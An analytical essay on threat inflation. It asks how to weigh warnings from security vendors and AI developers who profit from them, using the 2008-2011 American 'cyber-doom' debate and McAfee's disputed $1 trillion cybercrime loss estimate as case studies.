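# Commercial incentives and threat inflation in warnings about AI

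## Threat inflation and how to weigh a warning from someone who gains by it

Threat inflation means creating more concern about a danger than the evidence supports. Political scientists have used the idea to explain how governments win support for wars and military budgets, and critics of American cybersecurity policy later adopted it. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence because much of what the public hears about the dangers of AI comes from companies with something to sell. Some are security vendors, which sell products or services to protect against attacks, fraud or misuse. Others are AI developers, which train and sell AI models, and some of these also warn about AI and sell defences against it. Their warnings may be correct, but they are difficult for a listener to judge because the firms would have a reason to issue many of them even if they were wrong.

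### What counts as inflation

Threat inflation is usually defined, following the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, as an attempt by elites to create concern that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Brito and Watkins (2011) quote this definition in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, an article on American cybersecurity policy. It is difficult to apply to AI because someone has to supply the disinterested analysis, and the best-informed analysts often have a stake in the answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that providers generally know considerably more about a system's capabilities and limits than its users do. Experts also disagree with one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 of them. On false and misleading information, one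 expert rated every kind of actor at least highly vulnerable but acknowledged that this might not be the consensus, while another comment was that lawsuits were the biggest risk, since people already tolerate widespread misinformation.

*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004), a study of how the Bush administration sold the invasion of Iraq, offers a more workable test. Kaufmann, too, counts claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, but adds three signs that a reader can often look for in the speaker's own statements. The first is a series of worst-case claims about largely unrelated questions, which honest analysis would rarely produce. The second is a double standard that favours evidence of danger. The third is circular reasoning, as when officials treated Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons,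 and the supposed weapons as evidence of his intentions.

Writers also disagree about whether threat inflation has to be dishonest. In *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, Rosenberg (2025) reserves the term for knowing exaggeration and uses "threat emphasis" for speakers who sincerely believe a danger is massive. He admits that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing the speaker's intentions. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* uses a wider definition, under which a true statement can also inflate a threat. For example, someone who tells beginners on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches in the Canadian Rockies is telling the truth but leaving out the probability. The wider definition suits commercial warnings better, because outsiders can compare a claim with the evidence but can seldom tell what the speaker believed.

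Sincere people also overstate threats. Lin, in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace*, describes how this happens when information is thin. Analysts feel obliged to show policymakers the worst case, so they assume the attacker has every weapon it could have and never makes a mistake. They assume the defender, whose habits they know, will perform only averagely. The attacker then always comes out ahead, even when the two sides are evenly matched. Lin recalls Lyndon Johnson saying in 1967 that satellite photographs had shown American guesses about enemy missiles to be "way off", and that the country had been building things it did not need. The photographs settled the question without anyone having to judge the analysts' motives.

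### False, exaggerated, unproven, or only interested

People who distrust a warning tend to call it hype, a word that covers several complaints. One is that the claim is false. CBS's *60 Minutes* reported that hackers had caused blackouts in Brazil, but Brito and Watkins cite the later finding that the cause was sooty insulators. Another is that the claim exaggerates something true. The essay *FUD* (Florêncio, Herley and Shostack, 2016), short for "fear, uncertainty and doubt", gives the example of counts of malware samples, which may be accurate but don't measure how often the malware infects anything.

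A claim can be unproven without being false. The 2010 book *Cyber War* said that American agencies seemed to have found logic bombs, hidden code that does damage on command, throughout the electric grid, but it gave no evidence that a reader could examine. Brito and Watkins were right to call this speculation rather than call it false.

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Antivirus companies did much of the analysis of Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in June 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. They had products to sell, but they were right. Anyone with the skill could examine the code, which is why Brito and Watkins, who doubted nearly everything else in the cyber-war literature, accepted Stuxnet as a verifiable threat. They added that it showed such weapons were possible but not how likely an attack on a power grid was, a limit that applies to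 any single demonstration.

Whether a claim is false, exaggerated or unproven depends on the evidence, not on whether the speaker gains from it. A speaker can gain from a claim that has any of these faults or none.

### Why protection is hard to buy well

A seller's interest would matter less if buyers could judge protection by its results. *A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier, 2007) explains why buyers struggle to do so, using the economist George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers do not, so buyers offer the price of an average car. Owners of the best cars will not sell at that price, so average quality falls, buyers lower their offers, and the next-best cars disappear, until only the lemons are left. Schneier's security example is Secustick, a USB memory stick whose maker claimed that it erased itself after too many wrong passwords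 and that French intelligence had approved it. The website Tweakers.net tested the stick and found no self-destruct feature, no encryption and a password check that was easy to bypass. Schneier thinks such exposures are rare. The stick was simple, whereas a firewall is very hard to test well, and by the time a laboratory has finished, the vendor has released a new version.

Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, disputes one premise of this account, arguing that a buyer's ignorance does not make the seller knowledgeable. The owner of a burglar alarm can confirm that it sets and beeps, but cannot easily stage a representative burglary, and the next burglar will look for whatever gap the last test missed. Grigg borrows an example from the computer scientist Gene Spafford of a box with a light that signals a unicorn in the room, which even its maker could not show to work. On this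 view, a vendor can oversell in good faith. Research by the advisory firm Forrester for Microsoft and the security company RSA gives some support to the claim that buyers cannot judge what they buy. According to Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), nearly every company in that research rated its security controls equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely.

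Grigg also writes down what a rational buyer would want to calculate. Let an attack cost C and occur with probability p, so that the expected loss is C × p. If a product cuts the cost by a fraction S and the probability by a fraction s, its benefit is

C × p × (S + s − S × s).

Suppose an attack would cost $1 million and has a 2% chance of happening in a given year. The expected loss is $20,000, and a product that halves both the cost and the chance is worth $15,000 a year. If the true chance is 0.2%, the same product is worth $1,500. The buyer cannot tell from experience which figure is right. At a 2% risk, the probability of a year without an attack is 98% with no product and 99% with one that works, so a quiet year does little to show whether the product stopped an attack or there was none to stop. A seller who cannot demonstrate how well the product works can still raise the buyer's estimate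 of the chance of an attack, and what the buyer will pay rises in proportion.

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that security warnings have a logical problem as well as a commercial one. A break-in shows that a system was insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because an attack may still come. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a protective measure is necessary. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but even that does not disprove the advice against such passwords. The list of measures grows as people discover or imagine new attacks, and no evidence can shorten it. However, a prediction that something will happen within a stated period can be refuted.

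### Who gains from a warning

Security vendors have the clearest interest in inflating threats, since fear of an attack helps sell protection against it. AI developers' interests are more mixed. A developer that describes how much harm its model could do is also describing how capable the model is, and may hope to sell a defensive product or gain influence over regulation, but bad news about safety can also drive customers away. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* treats developers' reports on the misuse of their models as marketing, meant to win corporate buyers' trust by showing that the firm caught and stopped the abuse. It also defends the reports as informative, because only the developer can see how attackers use its models. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) is far more critical and holds that the industry's elites actively cultivate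 alarm. Commercial interests can also cause some harms to be neglected. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on addiction and the loss of skills through AI, lists corporate incentives among the reasons these harms get less attention than others, though it bases the list largely on perception and leaves the testing to later work.

Consultancies sell advice about whatever worries their clients. Forrester recommends that security managers use the developers' disclosures as "ammo" to get more budget, and closes by inviting clients to book a guidance session. Public agencies also compete for budgets. A body that exists to fight one threat has a reason to keep it looking serious, as Rosenberg notes, and officials suffer more for spending too little on a danger than for spending too much. Florêncio and colleagues borrow Peter Reuter's observation, from his work on drug statistics, that "mythical numbers"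 spread where one constituency wants a figure high and none wants it low or accurate. They contrast computer security with global warming and genetically modified food, where lobbies exist on both sides. AI is closer to those disputes, since companies that want light regulation gain by playing down its dangers.

Advocacy groups may have no product to sell, but they need members and donors who believe that a contribution buys something worthwhile. The Cato Institute chapter includes these groups in a general account of who gets heard. Learning about a threat takes a lot of time and money, and a citizen who would bear a tiny share of the cost of a bad policy has no reason to make the effort. People who stand to gain a great deal will pay for the research, hire the experts and do most of the talking.

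The press gains readers from alarming stories and can also make one source look like two. In September 2002 the *New York Times* reported on its front page, relying entirely on anonymous administration sources, that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. Vice President Cheney then cited the *Times* on television.

Critics of alarm also have audiences to keep and, sometimes, clients. Craggs's (2026) *WIRED* profile, *The Many Sides of Ed Zitron*, describes one of AI's loudest critics, a writer who has a podcast and a newsletter and also does public relations for AI companies. Brito and Watkins, who warned that inflated threats would lead to unjustified regulation, worked at the Mercatus Center, a research institute with a long record of opposing regulation. Microsoft employees wrote *FUD*. Anyone who gives a vendor's warning less weight because the vendor gains by it should judge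 attempts to debunk such warnings by the same standard.

### What a warning is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the discount. The odds that the threat is real, given the warning, equal the odds before the warning multiplied by how many times more likely the warning is if the threat is real than if it is not.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible threats are real. The base rate, or the chance that a threat is real before anyone warns about it, is then 10%. A careful source warns in 90% of the real cases and 10% of the unreal ones. That makes 90 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so a warning raises the chance that the threat is real to 50%. A seller warns in 95% of the real cases and 70% of the unreal ones. That makes 95 correct warnings and 630 false ones, so a warning raises the chance only to 95 in 725, or about 13%.

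The seller misses five real threats, while the careful source misses ten. The seller's warning still carries little information, because it would probably have come anyway, but it does raise the probability that a threat is real from 10% to 13%. A warning would lower that probability only if its source were more likely to warn about an unreal threat than a real one, and wanting to sell protection gives nobody a reason to do that. The profit motive therefore justifies staying close to the base rate, but not going below it. The seller's silence is informative, since only five of the 275 cases in which it gives no warning are real.

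Repetition adds less evidence than it seems to. A second seller with the same habits, judging independently, would raise the chance from 13% to 17%. A seller that passes on the first one's report adds no evidence, and neither does a newspaper that prints it.

A 13% chance may be enough to act on if the possible loss is large. The security specialist Anton Chuvakin has defended frightening messages on roughly these grounds; NewSchool's *Just say 'no' to FUD* quotes him as calling them risk management for dangers that are "unknown and unproven but seem large at first". That argument works for a single threat, but it fails when a buyer has to choose between several, because the money goes to the seller who exaggerates most. As Florêncio and colleagues observe, anything exaggerated tenfold looks small beside something exaggerated a thousandfold.

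A seller's warning is more credible when it comes with evidence that others can check. Suppose the seller publishes indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as a file fingerprint or a server address, that other organisations can use to see whether the same attacker reached them. Suppose too that outside checks confirm 90% of real threats and wrongly confirm 5% of unreal ones. The checks would then confirm about 86 of the seller's 95 correct warnings and about 32 of its 630 false ones, so a confirmed threat would have about a 73% chance of being real. Most of that confidence comes from the check, since the same result with no warning from the seller would have given 67%. The seller contributes by knowing where to look, which sometimes nobody else knows.

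The percentages here are invented, and no vendor publishes its own rate of false warnings. A listener has to estimate that rate from how the vendor's earlier warnings turned out.

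## The "cyber-doom" debate in American policy

Between about 2008 and 2011, American officials, consultants and retired intelligence chiefs warned repeatedly that an attack over computer networks could cripple the country. Enough time has passed to compare both their warnings and the claims of critics who called them inflated with events. Many of the warnings described a cyber-doom scenario, a hypothetical in which hackers knock out power, banking or transport and the economy or society then collapses. The best known appeared in *Cyber War*, the 2010 bestseller by Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on cybersecurity, and Robert Knake. They described refinery fires, colliding airliners, clouds of chlorine gas and a national blackout, with several thousand people dead, and wrote that any of several foreign states could do this "today, in fifteen minutes". Senator Carl Levin told a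 hearing the same year that the effects of cyberattacks could approach those of weapons of mass destruction.

### The comparison with Iraq

Brito and Watkins argued in 2011 that such warnings resembled the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq, above all because the public could not check the evidence. Clarke and Knake relied on unnamed sources for their most alarming claims. The incidents in their book that readers could verify were mostly denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with more requests than it can answer, like those against Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008. Such an attack can take a bank's website offline for a few hours, but it cannot derail a train. Clarke and Knake explained the lack of anything worse by suggesting that Russia was probably saving its best weapons for a war with NATO. That explanation makes their claim untestable, because the enemy's restraint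 could account for any number of years without a serious attack.

The argument for war had also merged different dangers. The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so officials could combine the more likely threat of chemical weapons with the far more destructive threat of nuclear ones. Brito and Watkins thought talk of "cyber threats" merged espionage, denial of service and physical sabotage in the same way. Their example was Mike McConnell, a former director of the National Security Agency, who warned in the *Washington Post* in 2010 that power grids and water systems were at risk. His evidence was a break-in at Google's email service, which was espionage.

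Another similarity was that official claims appeared to be independently confirmed once newspapers had reported them, as they had when Cheney cited the *New York Times*. In April 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, on the word of anonymous intelligence officials, that Chinese and Russian hackers had penetrated the electric grid. Representative Yvette Clarke cited the article at a hearing that July. When Senator Susan Collins introduced a cybersecurity bill in 2010, she began her list of recent attacks with the same press reports. Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe justified another bill by citing a warning from McConnell, an expert commission's report and the views of a consultant named Paul Kurtz. Kurtz had sat on that commission and was Richard Clarke's business partner, so the senators had fewer independent sources than their list suggested.

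### The commission and the doorknobs

Brito and Watkins's main example was *Securing Cyberspace for the 44th Presidency* (2008), a report by a commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS set up the commission in August 2007, after a series of computer break-ins at federal agencies, to advise the next president. Its chairs were two members of Congress, a Microsoft vice president and a retired general who worked for Deloitte. The members included employees of IBM, Cisco, Oracle, Verizon and the antivirus company McAfee, the chief executive of the security firm NetWitness, and several consultants, along with lawyers, academics and former officials. Many members worked for firms that would gain from higher spending on security. But the commission also wanted the government to set minimum standards and buy only secure products, which would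 have cost some of those firms money.

The commission wrote that the struggle in cyberspace "is a battle we are losing". As part of its evidence, it cited Defense Department officials who said that outsiders probed the department's computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compared this to counting how often someone tries a doorknob. A probe only tests whether a machine has a way in, and criminals, spammers and amateurs run programs that probe every website they can find. Other officials' figures for military networks ranged from thousands of probes a day to 360 million, so they were almost certainly counting different things. The commission did not say how many probes led to a break-in, which a reader would need to know to judge the danger.

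The commission had better evidence than the probes. It reported that in 2007 unknown foreign intruders had broken into the Departments of Defense, State, Homeland Security and Commerce, as well as NASA, and had read the defense secretary's unclassified email. The Commerce Department had taken one of its bureaus offline for several months. Brito and Watkins passed over this list quickly, objecting that it did not show a national security crisis or prove that the country was losing. They missed a more damaging admission near the end of the report, where the commission wrote that "we lack meaningful measures of security" and asked for research to develop them. Without them, the commission could not know who was winning. It still concluded that the struggle did more real damage every day to the economy and national security than any other threat, even though it was writing in December 2008, in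 the middle of a financial crisis.

Still, the report was a poor example of cyber-doom. The CSIS commission observed that people had expected cyberattacks to cause physical damage, such as opened floodgates and crashing aircraft, but that the actual damage was "informational". It worried mainly about foreign intelligence services stealing designs and secrets. But it also claimed, without evidence that an outsider could examine, that opponents had mapped American weaknesses and planned attacks that might cut off electricity in wartime. Brito and Watkins acknowledged the commission's emphasis on information only in the last part of their article, after presenting the report as a leading example of alarm.

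### The "cyber-industrial complex"

After arguing that the threat was inflated, Brito and Watkins considered who would profit. Their models were the "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's name for the alliance of the armed forces and the arms industry, and the supposed "missile gap" of 1960. That year the Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union had between 500 and 1,000 long-range missiles, which would have justified moving money to the Air Force from the Army and Navy. The CIA estimated 50. During the Cuban missile crisis two years later, the United States had 2,000 such missiles and the Soviet Union fewer than 100.

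By 2010 cybersecurity had begun to attract similar interests. Analysts expected the federal government to spend $10.5 billion a year on it by 2015, and Lockheed Martin, Boeing and other arms makers had opened cybersecurity divisions as they faced cuts to conventional weapons. McConnell had become a vice president of Booz Allen Hamilton, one of the government's ten largest suppliers of information technology. When the Air Force planned a headquarters for a new Cyber Command, communities in 18 states competed for it, and Bossier, Louisiana, began building an $11 million "cyber fortress". Maryland won the headquarters, and its governor welcomed the "endless economic opportunity".

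Brito and Watkins said that serious online threats existed and that firms and agencies had to spend money countering them. Their examples show that many people had a reason to exaggerate, but not whether the money prompted the warnings or came after them.

### What happens when the lights go out

Lawson (2011) took a different approach in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, a working paper for the research centre that employed Brito and Watkins. He assumed for the sake of argument that hackers could bring down power, transport and banking, and asked whether society would then collapse. He drew his evidence from real disasters, beginning with the bombing of cities.

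Military writers of the 1920s reasoned about bombers much as Clarke and Knake later reasoned about hackers. The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart argued in 1925 that a modern state was so complex and interdependent that a sudden air attack could paralyse it. The Second World War tested this claim with far more destruction than any hacker could cause. Britain, Germany and Italy all generated more electricity during the war than before it, and British and American studies found that bombing led to little looting or chaos. Even in Hiroshima, survivors organised rescues within minutes and restored power to some districts within a day.

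Sociologists who study disasters have found the same in peacetime. Panic, meaning fear that stops people from thinking clearly and breaks the bonds between them, is rare. On 11 September 2001, nearly half a million people left Lower Manhattan in an evacuation they largely organised themselves. When 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power in August 2003, New Yorkers directed traffic. Some people looted after Hurricane Katrina, but far more helped one another.

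Airpower theorists who predicted that bombing would cause social collapse had faced similar evidence earlier. New York had several blackouts in the 1930s that caused little disorder, but the theorists replied that a deliberate attack would be different. Bombing instead tended to make civilians angrier and more determined.

Lawson overstated his case in one respect. Drawing on the historian David Nye, he wrote that people stayed calm during blackouts from the 1930s through the end of the century. But in 1977, a 25-hour blackout in New York set off riots. Johansmeyer (2025), who studied whether a cyberattack could cause unrest by cutting off power, writes in *Lights Out* that the riots may have caused up to 80% of the economic damage. He regards 1977 as an outlier that grew out of existing grievances in the city, and New York's blackouts of 1965 and 2003 support him. A blackout can also do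 serious harm without causing unrest. Hurricane Ida left more than a million Louisiana households without power in the summer heat of 2021. Nobody rioted, but the storm and its aftermath killed more than 80 people, some through heat exhaustion.

Lawson also objected to the scenarios' effect on policy. If people think of a problem as war, they give it to the military, although most of what they call cyberwar is crime, spying or protest. He feared that the new Cyber Command's offensive mission would encourage other countries to build cyber weapons and might also do damage at home. The American military had recently shut down a jihadist web forum and, according to press accounts, disrupted unrelated computers and an American intelligence operation in the process. Thinking of the problem as a disaster leads to central control, because officials who expect the public to panic try to take charge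 of everything. Lawson's example was Senator Joseph Lieberman's proposal to let the president cut the country's internet connections to the rest of the world, which critics called a "kill switch". He preferred to spend money on repairing ageing infrastructure and helping local people and companies respond for themselves.

This part of his argument has less evidence than the historical part. Cyber Command was created after years of doom scenarios, but also after the break-ins that the CSIS commission had listed, which would have given the military a reason to reorganise anyway.

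### The reply from Princeton

*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), answered Brito and Watkins. The writer "reluctantly" agreed that large defence contractors had flocked to cybersecurity and often cared more about revenue than about solving problems. But the writer argued that the contractors could not have invented these problems, because researchers had been discussing them long before the contractors arrived. The post did not mention that the Center's director, Edward Felten, had been a member of the CSIS commission.

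The post turned the doorknob comparison around, arguing that if someone rattles your doorknob thousands of times a day, you live in a bad neighbourhood. But everyone on the internet faces such attempts, so their number is little evidence about the Pentagon in particular. It does mean that somebody will soon find any system left unsecured.

The deeper disagreement was over what to believe when the evidence is secret. Brito and Watkins wanted Congress to hold off on regulation until there was proof the public could review. Princeton CITP replied that nobody demands a public count of foreign spies and the harm they do before funding the CIA. Spies conceal their work, governments classify what they learn about it, and companies gain little by announcing that they have lost secrets, so the public record could look thin even if the threat were large. Secrecy can also lead people to do too little.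 The CITP writer had seen senior managers in the software industry dismiss cyber threats because nobody could show them hard data.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats a lack of public evidence as proof of safety, but it does not make the public claims more believable. The post recommended relying on cybersecurity experts, as the country relies on experts in spycraft. But many cybersecurity experts sell cybersecurity, and the Iraq war had shown the danger of the public trusting secret evidence. There was hardly any dispute about the remedy. Brito and Watkins, Clarke and Knake, the CSIS commission, the Princeton writer, and Michael Hayden, a former head of both the National Security Agency and the CIA, all thought that the government classified too much.

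Princeton CITP also disputed that denial-of-service attacks were the only verified kind, citing attacks on water systems. Brito and Watkins had made a narrower claim, about the evidence in Clarke and Knake's book. The Princeton writer acknowledged that hackers did not cause the 2003 blackout, but argued that an adversary can do on purpose what can happen by accident. Such attacks are possible, and Stuxnet had just shown that code could wreck machinery, but accidents are a weaker guide to how likely an attack is. An accident can strike any part of the grid at any time, whereas an attacker has to get into particular systems, understand them and make enough of them fail together.

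James Lewis, who had been project director of the CSIS commission, later made much the same point in CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020), writing that a catastrophe is easier to imagine than to produce. He added that nobody died in the 2003 blackout, but this may be wrong, since Lawson mentions a report that attributed as many as eleven deaths to it.

### What happened afterwards

Few cyber-doom scenarios included a date by which they could be tested. One exception was a January 1996 magazine cover story, "How We Lost the High-Tech War of 2007", illustrated with the Capitol in flames. The blog Technology Liberation Front observed that no such war took place.

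Johansmeyer, who worked for years in the insurance industry, compared the undated predictions with the record up to 2025. No cyberattack had caused a blackout that affected tens of millions of people. The most damaging attack on a power grid, in Ukraine in 2015, cut power to 230,000 people for one to six hours. In April 2022, soon after its full-scale invasion, Russia tried again to cut power, this time to about two million people, using malware designed to slow repairs, but the attack failed. That November, Russian bombing left 4.5 million Ukrainians without power. This record counts against Clarke and Knake's suggestion that Russia had much better cyber weapons in reserve, although they were writing about a war with NATO, which has not happened.

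Insurers' forecasts have also far exceeded actual losses. In 2015 the University of Cambridge and the insurance market Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which a cyberattack left 93 million people without power and cost between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. The 2003 blackout affected 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion. Johansmeyer doubts that a blackout affecting fewer than twice as many people could cost at least 24 times as much. His comparison leaves out how long the power stays off, which could explain much of the difference. But no cyber incident has cost more than $40 billion.

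Smaller disasters did happen. NotPetya, destructive malware released in Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies in many countries and caused about $10 billion in damage. In 2021 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, led to the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the eastern United States. Spies broke into the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, and later reached many organisations through software made by SolarWinds. Both espionage cases resembled what the CSIS commission had described in 2008, but The American Conservative pointed out that neither remotely resembled the "cyber Pearl Harbor" that officials had talked about for years.

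The commission was therefore right about espionage, but its ranking of the danger has not held up. It had put cybersecurity on a par with weapons of mass destruction and global jihad. A decade later its project director, Lewis, wrote in *Rethinking Cybersecurity* that cyberattack "does not threaten crippling surprise or existential risk". The claim that the country was losing also looks doubtful for at least one kind of harm, cyber catastrophes. By Johansmeyer's count, these have cost about $326 billion since 1998, more than 90% of it in the years up to 2008. He counts only events that cost at least $800 million and hit many victims at once, so his total leaves out most espionage and many ransomware attacks.

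Brito and Watkins were right to doubt predictions of catastrophe but less accurate about the threats that emerged instead. They advised policymakers to set aside cyberwar and concentrate on espionage and denial of service, the problems for which they believed there was evidence. That left out ransomware and destructive malware. They also expected companies to protect themselves well against theft, because a company bears the loss when its own secrets are stolen. But the SolarWinds intruders reached their victims through a supplier, so customers were harmed by a weakness in another company's security. Brito and Watkins had recognised this kind of spillover only for hijacked home and office computers. The regulation they feared also did not arrive in the form they expected, since Congress passed neither the Rockefeller–Snowe bill nor the bill Collins introduced with Lieberman.

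Later evidence has weakened their dismissal of the "logic bombs" in the electric grid more than their other doubts. Control Global's *A critical look at the CSIS Report "Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe"* (2020), a reply to Lewis, asserted that Russia and China had already placed malware in the American grid, and warned against judging a future war by what happens in peacetime. In February 2024 American security agencies announced that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group working for the Chinese state, had kept access to some infrastructure operators' networks for at least five years, and judged that it was preparing to disrupt those operators in a crisis. This gives official backing to part of what Clarke and Knake speculated in 2010, though they wrote of destructive code already in place and the agencies described hidden access.

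The warnings may also have helped to prevent what they predicted. Johansmeyer attributes the lack of large-scale disruption partly to two decades of better security, and frightened executives and legislators presumably paid for some of that security. This is a reasonable defence of people who warned that an attack would come if nobody acted. It is a weaker defence of Clarke and Knake, who wrote that a foreign state could already destroy American cities in fifteen minutes, given the defences of 2010.

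## Loss estimates and growth figures from security firms

In December 2008 the CSIS commission admitted that the United States lacked meaningful measures of security. The next month the antivirus company McAfee announced that companies worldwide had lost more than $1 trillion in a year to data theft and cybercrime, and American officials quoted the figure for years. A firm can produce misleading figures without lying if it multiplies the answers of a small sample into a worldwide total, reports how fast a crime has grown without saying how common it is, or leaves out victims who will never be customers.

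### The trillion-dollar estimate

Maass and Rajagopalan (2012) investigated, for the news organisation ProPublica, the history of a survey McAfee had commissioned on how the economic downturn was affecting the theft of company data. A marketing firm questioned about 1,000 technology executives around the world, and researchers at Purdue University analysed the answers and helped write the report. The companies estimated that they had lost an average of $4.6 million worth of intellectual property in 2008.

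McAfee released the report on 29 January 2009 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The $1 trillion figure appeared only in the press release, not in the report. Help Net Security's *Global recession increasing risks to intellectual property* repeats the key passage, in which McAfee reports that the surveyed companies lost a combined $4.6 billion and "projects" from this a worldwide loss of more than $1 trillion. McAfee's chief executive, David DeWalt, called the estimate conservative, according to Emirates 24/7.

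McAfee explained the calculation only in 2012, when ProPublica asked about it. Sal Viveros, the public relations official who had overseen the report, said that technology, marketing and sales staff had multiplied the average loss per company by the number of similar companies in the countries surveyed. At an average loss of $4.6 million, a total of $1 trillion requires about 217,000 companies, so more than 99% of the total came from companies outside the survey.

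The Purdue researchers had not produced the figure and did not believe it. Eugene Spafford, who headed their centre, said he was "kind of appalled" when he saw it in the news. His colleague Jackie Rees Ulmer had received a draft of the press release a few days early, and said she had almost certainly told McAfee that the figure was unsupportable. Viveros denied that Purdue had told the company this. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor whom McAfee listed as a contributor, learned of the figure only after the announcement and called its intellectual quality "below abysmal".

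By then, President Obama had used McAfee's figure in his first major speech on cybersecurity, in May 2009, and the policy review he was presenting had cited the company's press release in a footnote. Melissa Hathaway, who led the review, told ProPublica that she had trusted the number because it seemed to come from Purdue. She stopped using it after she looked into the method.

In July 2012, General Keith Alexander, the director of the National Security Agency, cited the $1 trillion figure again, along with an estimate that the theft of intellectual property cost American companies $250 billion a year. He credited the second figure to Symantec, another antivirus company, but Maass and Rajagopalan could not find anyone who had calculated it. Symantec had taken it from a paper that cited a 2003 speech by the director of the FBI. The FBI referred them to a Justice Department document that cited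 the US Trade Representative. That office referred them to a Chamber of Commerce paper, which cited the FBI.

McAfee later paid CSIS, the think tank behind the 2008 commission, to make a new estimate. The Washington Times (2013) reported estimated losses of $300 billion to $400 billion a year worldwide, less than half the earlier figure, and $24 billion to $120 billion in the United States. McAfee's announcement, which CSIS (2013) also published, put the American loss at $100 billion, near the top of the range.

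The estimates then rose again. Lewis's *Economic Impact of Cybercrime* reports that CSIS and McAfee put the worldwide loss at about $445 billion in 2014 and close to $600 billion three years later. *The Hidden Costs of Cybercrime*, a later report for McAfee by Lewis, Shank and Lostri, said losses were approaching $1 trillion. This does not show that the 2009 estimate was right, since that estimate was for a different year and came from a multiplication its own researchers rejected. In *McAfee Vastly Underestimates The Cost Of Cybercrime*, Morgan (2020), editor of the trade publisher Cybersecurity Ventures, considered even $1 trillion too low and wrote that DeWalt had been "on the money" in the first place.

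### How one answer becomes $10 billion

Two of the Microsoft researchers who later wrote *FUD* had already explained why surveys of losses go wrong. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, began with the usual method, which is to average the losses that respondents report and multiply by the population. If 1,000 people answer on behalf of 200 million, each of them represents 200,000 people. One person who reports losing $50,000 then adds

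$50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion

to the national estimate, even if the other 999 lost nothing. A single report of $7,500 lost to phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords or other details, adds $1.5 billion.

Mistakes in an opinion poll tend to cancel out, but those in a survey of losses do not, because nobody can report a negative loss. Someone who forgets a $500 loss takes $100 million off the estimate, while someone who remembers it as $50,000 adds $9.9 billion. The paper's title comes from surveys in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male ones. The averages should be equal, and most of the gap comes from a few men who claim very large numbers.

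A few survey answers can also distort official loss estimates. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, surveyed 4,917 people about identity theft and estimated a national loss of $15.6 billion, after excluding two answers that would have added $37.3 billion.

Another problem with surveys of rare crimes is that most respondents have nothing to report. Florêncio and Herley calculated that only about three of the 4,000 people surveyed by the research firm Javelin had been victims of phishing. Victims may also be more willing to respond. If they are five times as likely to respond as other people, the crime will look about five times as common as it is. And if 1% of people are victims and another 1% falsely claim to be, half of the reported cases could be made up.

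Florêncio and Herley concluded that "no faith whatever" could be placed in surveys of cybercrime losses. They were right that the surveys are unreliable, but they overemphasized errors that push the total up. Suppose that one person in 10,000 loses $5 million. About nine in ten surveys of 1,000 people will include no such victim and miss these losses, while most of the rest will include one and overstate the losses tenfold. Companies may also fail to notice a theft or decide to hide it. A bad survey therefore leaves the true loss unknown, which could be higher than the estimate.

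Florêncio and Herley advised ignoring any estimate that gives the average loss without the median (the loss of the middle victim when victims are ranked by loss) or some other measure of how concentrated the losses are. In a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner, the median loss was $200 and the average was $857, so a few large answers accounted for much of the total.

### Counting one crime at a time

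In February 2011 Detica, part of the arms manufacturer BAE, estimated in a report for the British government that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year. It attributed £21 billion of this to companies' losses from espionage and stolen business secrets. Many experts did not believe the estimate, and the chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence asked Anderson's group what the evidence supported.

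*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a reply by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, estimated each type of crime separately. It also distinguished between criminals' earnings, victims' losses, indirect costs such as lost trust in online shopping, and the cost of defence. Where possible, it used records instead of surveys. British banks, for example, recorded £135 million of fraud in 2010 from internet purchases with stolen card details. The paper treated this figure as a minimum because shops and cardholders bore some losses.

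"Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" (2012) estimated worldwide losses of $320 million a year from phishing attacks on bank customers, $97 million from fake antivirus software and $125 billion from tax fraud, an old crime that was moving online. The researchers marked which figures they had observed, which they had scaled up and which were probably too high or too low. They declined to give a grand total because they expected people to quote it without the warnings, as had already happened with McAfee's estimate.

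For many crimes, Anderson and colleagues had only British figures, so they multiplied by 20 to get global estimates, because Britain accounted for about 5% of the world economy. But they said where they had done this and urged "utmost caution" with the results.

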